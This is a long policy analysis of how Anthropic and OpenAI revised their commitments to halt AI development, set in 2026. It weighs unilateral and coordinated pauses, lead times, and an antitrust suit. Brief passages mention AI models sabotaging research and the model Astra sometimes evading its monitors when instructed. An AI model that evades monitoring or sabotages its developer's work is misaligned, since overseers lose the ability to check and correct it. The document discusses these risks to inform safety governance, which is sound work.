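At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust but does not need its consent. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so it can announce a change and start relying on it the same day. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides on changes after an internal committee has reviewed them, and the board can reverse the decision.

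Requiring the Trust's consent might add little protection. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. He also considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Developers need some way to revise their frameworks. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its full rounds of testing from three months to six, because teams had been testing often at the expense of testing well. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as a reason for stronger protections, because it decided that the level of ability it had set as the threshold was not dangerous enough. Both changes seem reasonable, but Anthropic uses the same procedure to change its testing schedule as it does to change whether it has to stop training.

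A promise that a company can revise still has some force, because revising it can hurt the company. Staff may resign, customers may lose trust, and journalists can compare the old text with the new. Suppose these losses would come to $4 billion, and a halt costs $1 billion a month. A company that cared only about money would keep to a halt of up to four months and amend its framework to avoid a longer one. If nobody knows how to build the safeguard, the halt has no foreseeable end, so amending is almost certain to be cheaper and the promise is at its weakest.

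### What version 3.0 replaced

In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm until it had measures that would keep the risks acceptable. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did, apart from the footnote about careless competitors.

Anthropic gave up the general commitment in version 3.0 of its framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It turned the strongest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and set more modest plans for itself. Some of those plans are still firm, such as maintaining its existing protections against known weapons. For more dangerous abilities, the company mostly promises to do certain work and report on it.

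Anthropic lists the work in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public set of goals for security, alignment, policy and safeguards against misuse. It calls these goals ambitious but achievable, and says they are "not hard commitments". It grades its own progress and promises to try not to weaken a goal just because it has failed to reach it.

Some of the goals are demanding. Anthropic aimed to match its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks by January 2027, and in February it had only moderate confidence that it would. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic built an automated system, compared the system's results with those of bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early.

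By April 2026 Anthropic had completed its roadmap goal of launching "moonshot" security projects and replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects. Launching a project is a sensible first step, but a company can do it without ever producing the security it needs. The old policy's halt provision required Anthropic to have the safeguard before continuing, whereas under the roadmap it can make good progress, report this honestly and continue without the safeguard.

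Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. In each one it must discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds, whether it meets the matching industry recommendations, and why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. If it considers the total risk from the industry high but continues partly because rivals pose the same risk, it must also compare its models and safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

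*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), credits this change with giving Anthropic a regular way to signal that it finds the industry's risk unacceptably high, even when it decides to proceed. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason to avoid concluding that the risk from its own models was unacceptably high, because it would then have had to stop.

The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to continue. This gives the Trust a veto over the decision. However, the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy, so it could amend the policy to remove that veto.

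### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic says it expected the original policy to push its own staff to build safeguards and encourage other companies to adopt similar rules. It also expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments and competitors that the danger was real. It expected governments to be ready to help by the time models needed protections that no company could provide alone.

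The first two hopes largely came true. Anthropic built its third-level protections, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy. The other hopes mostly did not come true. Test results were too ambiguous to persuade outsiders, and the US government gave priority to competitiveness and economic growth. The highest levels of Anthropic's policy might require government help, and there was no sign that it was coming.

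Anthropic called this a collective action problem because, if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The company considered keeping the old structure and defining the fourth and fifth safety levels so they would be easy to meet. To its credit, it rejected this because it would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. With a weakened fourth level, the company would have appeared to keep its promise, and outsiders would have had trouble seeing what had changed. Version 3.0, by contrast, makes the gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations easy to see.

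### When Anthropic still commits to delay

An appendix to version 3.0 describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour creates a duty for Anthropic. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which the company defines as models that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
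| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does so |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

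The definition of "highly capable" is narrow. A model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon would not require a delay under any of these scenarios unless it also crossed the AI-research threshold.

The first two scenarios also leave a gap between them. If a competitor with weak or unknown safeguards is about to build a highly capable model, Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it is not clearly in the lead and lacks strong evidence that all its competitors are careful. The gap is deliberate, since this situation motivated the rewrite. It is also probably the most likely situation in a close race.

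Missing evidence has the same effect. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies, so it will have to use its judgement. Version 2.2 required it to apply the safeguards if it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, whereas under version 3 it may continue if it cannot establish what its competitors are doing.

The duty in the first scenario lasts only as long as the lead, and a pause uses up the lead. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead and considers any lead over three months significant. If it stops and its competitors don't, the duty expires after six months. That is enough time to build a safeguard that takes four months, but if the safeguard takes two years, Anthropic may continue without it once the duty expires. The scenario therefore gives the company some time to finish safeguards it already knows how to build, but does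 not require it to wait for one that nobody has invented.

If every frontier developer adopted the same three scenarios and none could build the safeguards, whether they stopped would depend on what each believed the others would do. If each expected the others to continue, nobody would be clearly in the lead, and nobody could make a strong argument for safety. None would have to delay, so they would all cross the threshold. But if each had clear evidence that the others would stop short of the threshold, each would arguably fall under the first scenario and have to stop as well. The scenarios could therefore help sustain a joint halt that the developers could verify, but they would not start one.

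### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months. None of the revisions restored the general commitment to stop.

- **Version 3.1, 2 April.** Anthropic clarified that its AI-research threshold concerns the pace of progress in AI, which is different from how much researchers get done. It also made explicit that it may pause in situations the three scenarios do not cover.
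- **Version 3.2, 29 April.** The Trust gained the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The company also has to brief it regularly.
- **Version 3.3, 26 May.** Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
- **Version 3.4, 8 July.** Anthropic revised the AI-research threshold again and changed who may read the unredacted Risk Reports.

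Anthropic described the two clarifications in version 3.1 as minor. The one about pausing gave it no new power, since a company can always stop its own work. But it did make clear that the three scenarios were not a complete list of the reasons Anthropic might pause, as some readers had thought.

The revision of the weapons threshold is harder to classify as stricter or looser. In February, a model met the threshold if it gave significant help with weapons capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The revised threshold includes weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, which makes it easier to reach. But it also requires the model to replace scarce expertise, which is a higher bar than significant help.

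The July change to the AI-research threshold excludes the case where AI capabilities improve at a steady rate but would improve at only a third of that rate without help from AI. Anthropic's reason is that other factors might be slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, so the trend might never accelerate. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it says has "proven difficult to operationalize". The reasoning is coherent, but a company in this position would rely heavily on AI for its research without having reached the threshold.

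The new rule on access weakened one internal check. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read the full Risk Reports. Now at least 200 employees must receive them, and the others get versions with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information, which are good reasons for a company worried about theft. But fewer people can now notice if a public report leaves out something important. Anthropic partly made up for this by promising, in the same version, to disclose every redaction in the public report.

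The framework did not steadily weaken from one version to the next. The Trust has more influence over external review than it had in February, and Anthropic published a changelog each time. But the rules changed about once a month, so an employee or a government relying on one of them had to keep checking whether it still applied.

### After the November determination

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its AI-research threshold. It does not appear to have said which of the three scenarios, if any, applied. Zinner reports that the company was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports. Version 3.4 of the policy was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

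Anthropic most likely fell between the two scenarios and so had no duty to delay. The first scenario requires clear evidence that a company will imminently develop a highly capable model and that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic could count as such a company, because it based its determination partly on what it expected from future models, but the public evidence about competitors such as Google DeepMind was mixed. The second scenario doesn't fit well either, because it requires strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have such a model can contain the risk.

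It delayed anyway. On 30 November it announced pauses in pretraining and general release. Amodei presented the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of its belief in the legislation he was proposing, not as a duty under the policy.

The delay seems to have been voluntary, so the policy does not set a condition for ending it. Under the first scenario, Anthropic would have needed a strong argument that it had contained the risk, unless it lost its lead. Instead, it can start pretraining in January without such an argument.

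Anthropic published its last Risk Report on 14 August, so the next is due by the middle of February 2027. In it, Anthropic will have to state whether it thinks it has crossed the threshold and whether it meets the matching recommendation. An external review is compulsory if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. This rule may not apply, because Anthropic met the threshold through its overall pace and has not said that any particular model crosses it.

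### Whether the old promise was wise

The argument against the old promise is that keeping it could have set Anthropic back a long way without making anyone safer. If the policy had required protection against the most capable states, the company might have had to stop for years while others trained similar models with weaker security. Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He also thinks Anthropic has more influence on its competitors when it is in the lead. He says that when job candidates choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, they tell the firms they turned down, and those firms then take more interest in the practice. Anthropic would have little of this influence if it fell far behind.

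Another defence builds on Holden Karnofsky's view that the threat of a halt works mainly as a deadline. A deadline motivates people who think they can meet it. Engineers told to produce something impossible are more likely to ignore the deadline or redefine the task, and they may do better work if the goal is hard but achievable. Anthropic's early success with its jailbreak goal is some evidence for this, although the company chose the goal and graded the result.

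The strongest reply is that the footnote in version 2.2 already let Anthropic continue if it could point to a careless competitor. Anthropic could have kept its promise to stop and used this exception when it had the evidence. Version 3.0 instead reversed the default, so the company may continue unless it can show that its rivals are either absent or careful. The collective action problem explains why Anthropic needed an exception, but it is a weaker reason for making continuation the default.

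The rewrite also changes more than the reason for it justifies. A company may be unable to achieve SL5 alone, but it does not need its competitors' help to refrain from using a model that might sabotage its research. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation on sabotage, so it could have kept an unconditional promise about that and made only the security requirements depend on others.

An unconditional promise might also have had political value, because governments would have had to take notice if a leading developer had stopped and explained publicly that it could not make its next model safe. Anthropic found that test results alone did not persuade them. Its policy never reached the point of requiring it to stop over a safeguard it could not achieve, so nobody knows whether a halt would have been more persuasive.

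On balance, the old promise was probably too broad to keep in every case, and Anthropic was right to admit this before it reached the higher levels. But a narrower change would have dealt with most of the problem while giving up less.

### Whether Anthropic broke it

Even an unwise promise can be wrong to break, but Anthropic probably did not break this one in the narrow sense. It had a procedure for amending the policy, and the lapses it has admitted were minor, such as finishing a round of tests three days late in 2024. Two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI-research threshold then in force, though it found a crossing increasingly difficult to rule out. If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. It published a report on the model's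 sabotage risks anyway.

Critics have a stronger case if they focus on the commitment's purpose, which was to make Anthropic stop when it would prefer to continue. Anthropic withdrew the commitment because it foresaw that situation. Some commenters say that Anthropic staff had described the policy to them as binding. If so, those staff either misunderstood how easily the board could change it or gave a misleading impression.

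The published text also gave people reason to rely on the promise. When Anthropic made the policy more flexible in October 2024, it assured readers that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A careful reader would have expected the tests and the list of protections to change, but could reasonably have thought the central commitment would stay. Anthropic had called the policy a living document, but that is a vague warning for someone deciding whether to work there.

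An earlier change might have alerted such a reader. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels. Two months later it put its third-level protections into effect, with the fourth level still largely undefined. When the company later gave up its commitment to the safeguards, the highest of them had never been specified in much detail.

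It is therefore fairer to say Anthropic withdrew its promise than broke it. The difference may not matter much to someone who had relied on the promise.

Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in late October gives the critics some further support. He concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators, and that it was playing down to investors its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks on its own, so his prediction was too pessimistic, at least for a delay of that length. The episode suggests that the company will sometimes do more than its policy requires, but it also means that outsiders have to judge the company's intentions because they can no longer rely on a rule.

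### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced its rewrite on 18 August 2026, eleven days after it warned that Astra might be Critical. Axios reports that the company explained the rewrite by saying that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds and that most of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the April 2025 text seems to remain in force.

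Anthropic changed its rules before its models reached the higher levels and published the replacement immediately. OpenAI had less time, because it was about to find that it had a Critical model and no Critical standard to apply to it. It was also adding a standard that it had always said it would add, not replacing an existing one. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which explained the April 2025 version, introduced Safeguards Reports, in which the company sets out how it designs strong protections and verifies that they work. OpenAI therefore had a process for judging safeguards more than a year before Astra, and lacked only the standard for the most dangerous models.

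Adding that standard would strengthen the framework, but OpenAI might write it to fit what it has already done. Astra went on sale in September, so a standard that Astra's safeguards did not meet would imply that OpenAI had released the model too early. To avoid tailoring the standard to Astra, the company could explain which attackers and failures it covers, and then ask an outside reviewer to judge Astra against it.

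In August, OpenAI described the framework as a guide for identifying progress and planning its response as new abilities emerged. That description understates the framework, which includes an instruction to halt. The new version will be firmer than the old one if OpenAI keeps that instruction and states what would end the halt. If OpenAI instead makes halting one option among several, it will have done much the same as Anthropic.

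At the end of 2025, five companies had firm promises to halt development. Within the next eight months, three of them, counting Meta's revision in April 2026, had changed the promise or begun rewriting the framework that contained it.

### Making a framework harder to weaken

A company could make its promises more durable by applying changes that tighten the rules at once but delaying changes that loosen them by six months. Loosening the rules could also require the consent of the Trust or a similar body, and never apply to a model that the company has already begun to train. In the earlier example, the company could no longer avoid a $6 billion halt by accepting a $4 billion loss of trust, because the old rule would apply for six months even if the company amended it.

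Such a rule would mainly prevent last-minute changes. Anthropic's rewrite would still have taken effect well before the November determination, in late August 2026 instead of February. The rule also would not help a company build a missing safeguard. It would give employees, customers and governments half a year's notice that the company intended to give up a protection, and time to try to persuade it not to.

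## Whether one developer should hold an indefinite pause

A notice period makes a promise harder to drop, but the company still has to decide whether to keep the promise. Suppose its newest model has crossed a threshold and nobody can say when the required safeguard will exist. The company can stay paused, selling its older models and working on the safeguard for as long as its money lasts, or it can proceed with less protection than it promised.

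Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote on 30 November that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop development if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Neither statement covers the more likely situation, in which a safeguard may well be possible but nobody has developed it yet.

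### The case for holding

A required safeguard changes what a developer does only when the developer would rather do without it. If the company drops the requirement whenever compliance becomes expensive, the framework adds no protection beyond the safeguards the company would have chosen anyway. On this view, the requirement exists for cases like a long, expensive pause.

Holding the pause makes particular sense when the missing safeguard is protection against theft of the model's weights. If a company trains a more dangerous model that it can't protect, a rival may steal it. There is then little benefit in keeping a careful company in the lead, which is the usual reason to continue.

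A costly halt is also better evidence of danger than a warning. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the next generation of models is too dangerous to build. Suppose also that companies would always issue a warning if the danger were real, but would issue one 80 percent of the time even if it weren't, because warnings advertise how powerful their products are. A warning would then raise the government's estimate only to about 12 percent. If a company would halt for a year 50 percent of the time when the danger was real and 2 percent of the time when it wasn't, a halt would raise the original 10 percent estimate to about 74 percent.

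The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a short or partial pause persuades fewer people. After Anthropic announced its six-week delay, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and planned to spend that time on later stages of training anyway. Nobody could ask that about a year without new models, but the company would still have to publish enough evidence for other specialists to check. Otherwise, governments might attribute the halt to money trouble or a failed training run.

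### The case against

The main objection is that somebody less careful would take the lead. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He also thinks building it too fast is reckless, and wants a middle course.

A paused company would also fall behind in safety research. Its researchers would be studying models that grew more outdated each month, and some failures may appear only in more capable ones. A competitor would encounter those failures first, and might not look hard for them or publish what it found. Some researchers would probably leave for companies that were still training models, and take their methods with them.

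Another objection is that a pause would delay AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that was cured only a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a year's delay would lead to a great many deaths. But a pause by one company delays the benefits only until the next company catches up. If competitors are three months behind, patients wait about three months. The delay is long only if nobody catches up, in which case the pause has not given the lead to a careless developer, so the two objections can't both apply at full strength.

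Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, puts rough numbers on the argument about careless rivals. If advanced AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60 percent chance when somebody else does, then Anthropic stopping alone would double the risk of disaster from 20 to 40 percent.

That conclusion changes if other developers might follow. Suppose the risk would fall to 5 percent if every developer waited for the safeguard. Holding the pause is then the better choice if it has more than about a 57 percent chance of getting all the others to stop, which is a lot to expect from one company's example. If the rival's risk is 25 percent instead of 40, the threshold falls to 25 percent, and if the rival is as careful as Anthropic, any chance is enough. A company that thinks highly of its own safety work will tend to overestimate how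 much riskier its rival is.

RogerDearnaley's argument also assumes that only the winner's model matters. If the rival builds its model anyway a few months later, the world faces both risks. Suppose the careful company's model has a 20 percent risk of causing a disaster, the rival's has a 40 percent risk, and the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.6, or 52 percent, compared with 40 percent if the careful company stays out. Continuing is safer only if being first lets the careful company make its rival's model less dangerous.

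Amodei gives some reasons to think that a pause by one developer might reduce safety. He expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly, and thinks a leading company can induce its competitors to adopt its safety practices. But he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that a company that isn't leading can still influence others to some extent. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic induces other companies to race to superintelligence as well as to compete on safety. Mowshowitz considers this a poor trade-off because he finds Anthropic's own safety standards "still woefully inadequate".

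### What evidence would make Anthropic stop

Amodei's condition for stopping is hard to meet because it concerns whether safe AI is possible at all. Somebody could believe safe AI is possible but expect it to take twenty years of research, and think the next model would be unsafe. Read literally, his statement would still allow Anthropic to build that model.

Failed research would also be slow to change a developer's belief that a safeguard is possible. Suppose Anthropic's leaders are 90 percent sure that it is, and think a serious six-month effort would have a 20 percent chance of finding it if they are right. It would take ten failures in a row, or five years, to bring their confidence below 50 percent. Even if each effort had a 50 percent chance, it would take four failures, or two years, which is still much longer than the leads in this race.

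Amodei's view makes this slower still. He thinks the risks depend heavily on the choices AI developers make, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. There is a lot of truth in this. Anthropic, for example, traced some misbehaviour to faulty training environments. But leaders who hold this view can attribute almost any failure to poor execution, and conclude that they should work more carefully rather than stop.

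Some findings should count against it. One would be a run of models in which each fix for misalignment failed on the next model, even though researchers had more time and better tools. Another would be a model that could reliably evade every monitor its developer knew how to build, and that researchers could not distinguish from a well-aligned model by testing. Parts of this have already happened. Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to, and alignment training often generalises poorly. But these problems have not all occurred together, and the companies have had some success fixing them.

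Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described scenarios in which alignment is fairly easy, very hard or impossible. The company did not say how likely it thought each was, and hoped that evidence would show which was true. A more useful commitment would give a probability and a date. The company could promise, for example, to stop if it thought there was less than an 80 percent chance of having a safeguard by the time the next model needed it. Outsiders could then compare its forecasts with what happened.

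Anthropic's current delay leaves some room for an indefinite pause. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company would postpone pretraining beyond January if needed, but the company has not published what would make a longer delay necessary.

### A simple model of lead time

The downside of a pause depends mostly on the developer's lead over its nearest competitor, measured in time, and how long it needs to build the safeguard. Suppose both companies progress at the same speed, the leader stops completely at the threshold, and the competitor never stops. The leader's remaining advantage is then its lead minus the length of the pause.

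| Lead | Time to build the safeguard | Who passes the threshold first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | The careful developer, with the safeguard and a month to spare |
| 3 months | 12 months | The competitor, without the safeguard and 9 months ahead |
| 3 months | Unknown | The competitor, by a margin that grows every month |
| 12 months | 12 months | Both at the same time, only one of them with the safeguard |

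If the safeguard takes two months to build, a careful developer that pauses loses some revenue and most of its lead, but it still releases first and does so safely. Continuing without the safeguard would be hard to justify in that case. If the safeguard takes twelve months, another company releases an unprotected model three months after the careful developer would have released one.

A developer rarely knows in advance which case it is in. But it can pause for almost as long as its lead lasts without changing who arrives first, and by then its engineers will know more about the safeguard. It faces the hard decision only when the lead has nearly run out. Anthropic's current policy follows this logic when the company is clearly ahead, since it requires the company to delay only while it keeps its lead.

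Competitors' speed can change during a pause. Some improve their models by distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. If the leader stops releasing stronger models, those competitors lose a source of training material and the lead lasts longer. But if the leader's staff move to a competitor, the lead runs out sooner.

### How long the leads were in December 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far models with downloadable weights trail the best closed ones. He took each open model's benchmark score and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Other well-known open models were between 71 and 130 days behind when their weights came out.

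Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap between closed and open models at about 4.4 months in September, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The two estimates are more credible because they roughly agree despite using different methods. Both suggest that if a dangerous ability appears in a public closed model, anyone will be able to download a model with similar ability within about three to six months.

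These figures leave out unreleased models, as Raschka points out. Twenty-seven days before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that the model might be Critical, so OpenAI had the ability for at least that long before any comparison of public models could count it. If closed developers usually hold a model back for a month and open developers publish theirs at once, a measured gap of 93 days is actually about four months. But open developers may have unreleased models too, which would shorten the gap. Benchmark scores are also an imperfect guide to dangerous abilities.

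A frontier developer's closest competitors are mostly other closed developers. Amodei, as quoted by StanislavKrym, writes that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He has an interest in making a six-week delay look large, but his estimate for Chinese models is an upper limit, so it is compatible with Raschka's.

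On any of these estimates, a developer could pause alone for a month or two and probably stay ahead, but it could not pause for a year without losing its lead. The target date for the SL5 standard for securing model weights is 2028 or 2029, so competitors would almost certainly pass a developer that paused until it reached SL5.

### Why some forecasters want years

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, accepts that leads are short but draws a different conclusion from Amodei's. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He and his colleagues do not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems helping with the research. The US lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown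 they think is needed, so they think an international agreement is probably necessary.

They would still pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to reach an agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume development, but go as slowly as they could without losing. Even this much more cautious group therefore treats a pause without China as a way to get an agreement.

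Lifland is also less impressed by Anthropic's delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", but in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay pushes dangerous abilities back by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. The effect is small because Anthropic has delayed one training run while the rest of its research continues. If the model is roughly right, outsiders should pay much more attention to what a company stops than to how long it stops.

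The same model predicts that Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new AI model to improve later ones would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up. These forecasts are very uncertain, but the comparison makes sense because the wait would apply repeatedly.

If the AI Futures Project is right that alignment research will take years, pauses by a single developer are far too short to produce the safeguard, and their main value is political. A few well-timed delays of several months might be enough if Amodei is right that careful work can make the risk very small without stopping. Nobody can reliably estimate how long alignment research will take, but the record so far should make developers cautious about assuming that it will take months.

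### Pausing together

If every developer pauses at the same time, none falls behind the others. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a five-step scheme of this kind in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023).

1. Developers, or evaluators working with them, test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work of their own.
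4. Researchers study the dangerous ability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to get developers to take part. Public pressure could support a voluntary scheme, or the companies could sign a contract with each other. They could all hire the same auditor, who would tell them when to pause without sharing one company's secrets with the rest. Governments could also require them to pause by law.

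A developer that reports a dangerous model today stops alone. Under the scheme its rivals would stop too, so it would lose less by reporting honestly. But the scheme needs a rule for when developers that are slightly behind must stop. If they may keep working until they reach the same threshold, they catch up while the leader waits, which gives the leader a reason not to report. If they must stop at once, they give up work on models that are not yet dangerous. Developers would have to agree on the rule before any of them found a dangerous model.

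A group of companies that pauses together can also run out of time, once the best developer outside the group catches up. By Amodei's figures, the leading US companies might get six months or more by pausing together, while one of them pausing alone might get two or three. By Raschka's figures, which count only public models, the group would get about three months before a downloadable Chinese model matched their best released ones. That would be enough time for many security improvements, but a pause long enough to build a safeguard that took years would still need China's participation.

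#### OpenAI's proposal for shared standards

OpenAI and Anthropic have moved closer together on slowing or stopping AI development. In June 2026, Anthropic wanted the world to have a way to slow or pause it, whereas OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI still wants governments involved, but it has since called for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop".

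Its proposal of 30 November has two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in his commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is to set "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold.

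OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next piece of text is about as hard for the model as picking among eight equally likely options. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly, which makes it easier to agree on than a judgement about danger. But reinforcement learning or better tools can make a model much better at hacking without improving its perplexity on ordinary text, so perplexity could serve as an early warning but could not replace tests of particular abilities. Developers would also have to agree on the text used for the measurement and keep it out of their training data.

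Constantin notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen if one did not. Downes concludes that the proposal is an elaborate way of saying "there are no limits". That criticism is too harsh on the requirement to demonstrate safeguards, which would halt every participant if nobody could build them. But it is fair about the proposal as it stands, because a developer that judges its own safeguards can always find them sufficient. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", which is in tension with an indefinite halt.

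OpenAI says it paused its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

#### The antitrust suit

Any agreement among competitors to slow down may be illegal. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They want to represent paid subscribers nationwide and argue that a slowdown makes a subscription less valuable.

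The alleged agreement took place largely in public. Amodei's September essay called for cooperation on a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the day it was published. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

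The suit may fail, because US antitrust law punishes agreements, and executives who praise each other's ideas in public have not necessarily made one. A detailed scheme like Alaga and Schuett's contract would be easier to challenge, and they name competition law as one of the main obstacles to their proposal. A safety motive may not make such an agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected public safety.

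Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually, and Fortune reports that they accept that companies may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption. If the plaintiffs are right about the law, a company may pause alone but needs the government's help to pause with others. Pausing alone is the kind of pause most likely to let a rival take the lead.

Amodei had asked for something close to this in his essay, where he wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The government would not have to take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Sharing safety methods probably carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a date to stop training, so Altman could be right about the first and Amodei about the second.

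### What would settle the disagreement

People who agree about the value of safety still disagree about whether one developer should hold an indefinite pause, mainly because they expect different outcomes. Evidence could help resolve some of these disagreements.

| Disagreement | Holding looks better if | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How long the safeguard will take | It will arrive before the lead runs out | Developers publish dated forecasts for each safeguard, and outsiders score them |
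| How far ahead the developer is | The lead is long, counting unreleased models | Every frontier developer reports its internal test results to a confidential outside body |
| How much more dangerous the next developer is | The difference is small | The same outside team tests the safeguards of every company |
| Whether being first makes rivals' models safer | It does little | Evidence that competitors copy the leader's safeguards, or that its defensive tools stop real attacks |
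| Whether others would follow a long halt | Governments or rivals would respond | Governments state in advance what evidence would make them act |

Collecting evidence on lead times and rivals' safeguards would take months. The evidence would be useful whichever side was right, because a developer that doesn't know its lead can't tell whether a two-month pause would do it little harm or ruin it. Companies have little reason to reveal their position to one another, so an outside body would have to collect it.

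It is much harder to find out how others would respond to a long halt. Investors reacted calmly to Anthropic's six-week delay, but nobody has seen how a government would react if a leading company stopped for a year and published its reasons. A developer could learn something before stopping by privately showing officials its evidence and asking what they would do. It would have a good reason to maintain the pause if they would require its competitors to stop too. If they would do nothing, it should expect to lose its lead, and it could defend a longer pause only by arguing that its own model would add to the danger regardless of which company was ahead.

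## Handing the decision to governments

A developer with a paused model and no safeguard can tell a government about the danger, ask it for help, or let it decide whether work continues. If the developer lets the government decide, it must stay paused until it gets an answer and then accept it, whereas only telling officials about the danger leaves it free to resume work while they are still reviewing the information.

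### What the frameworks promise governments

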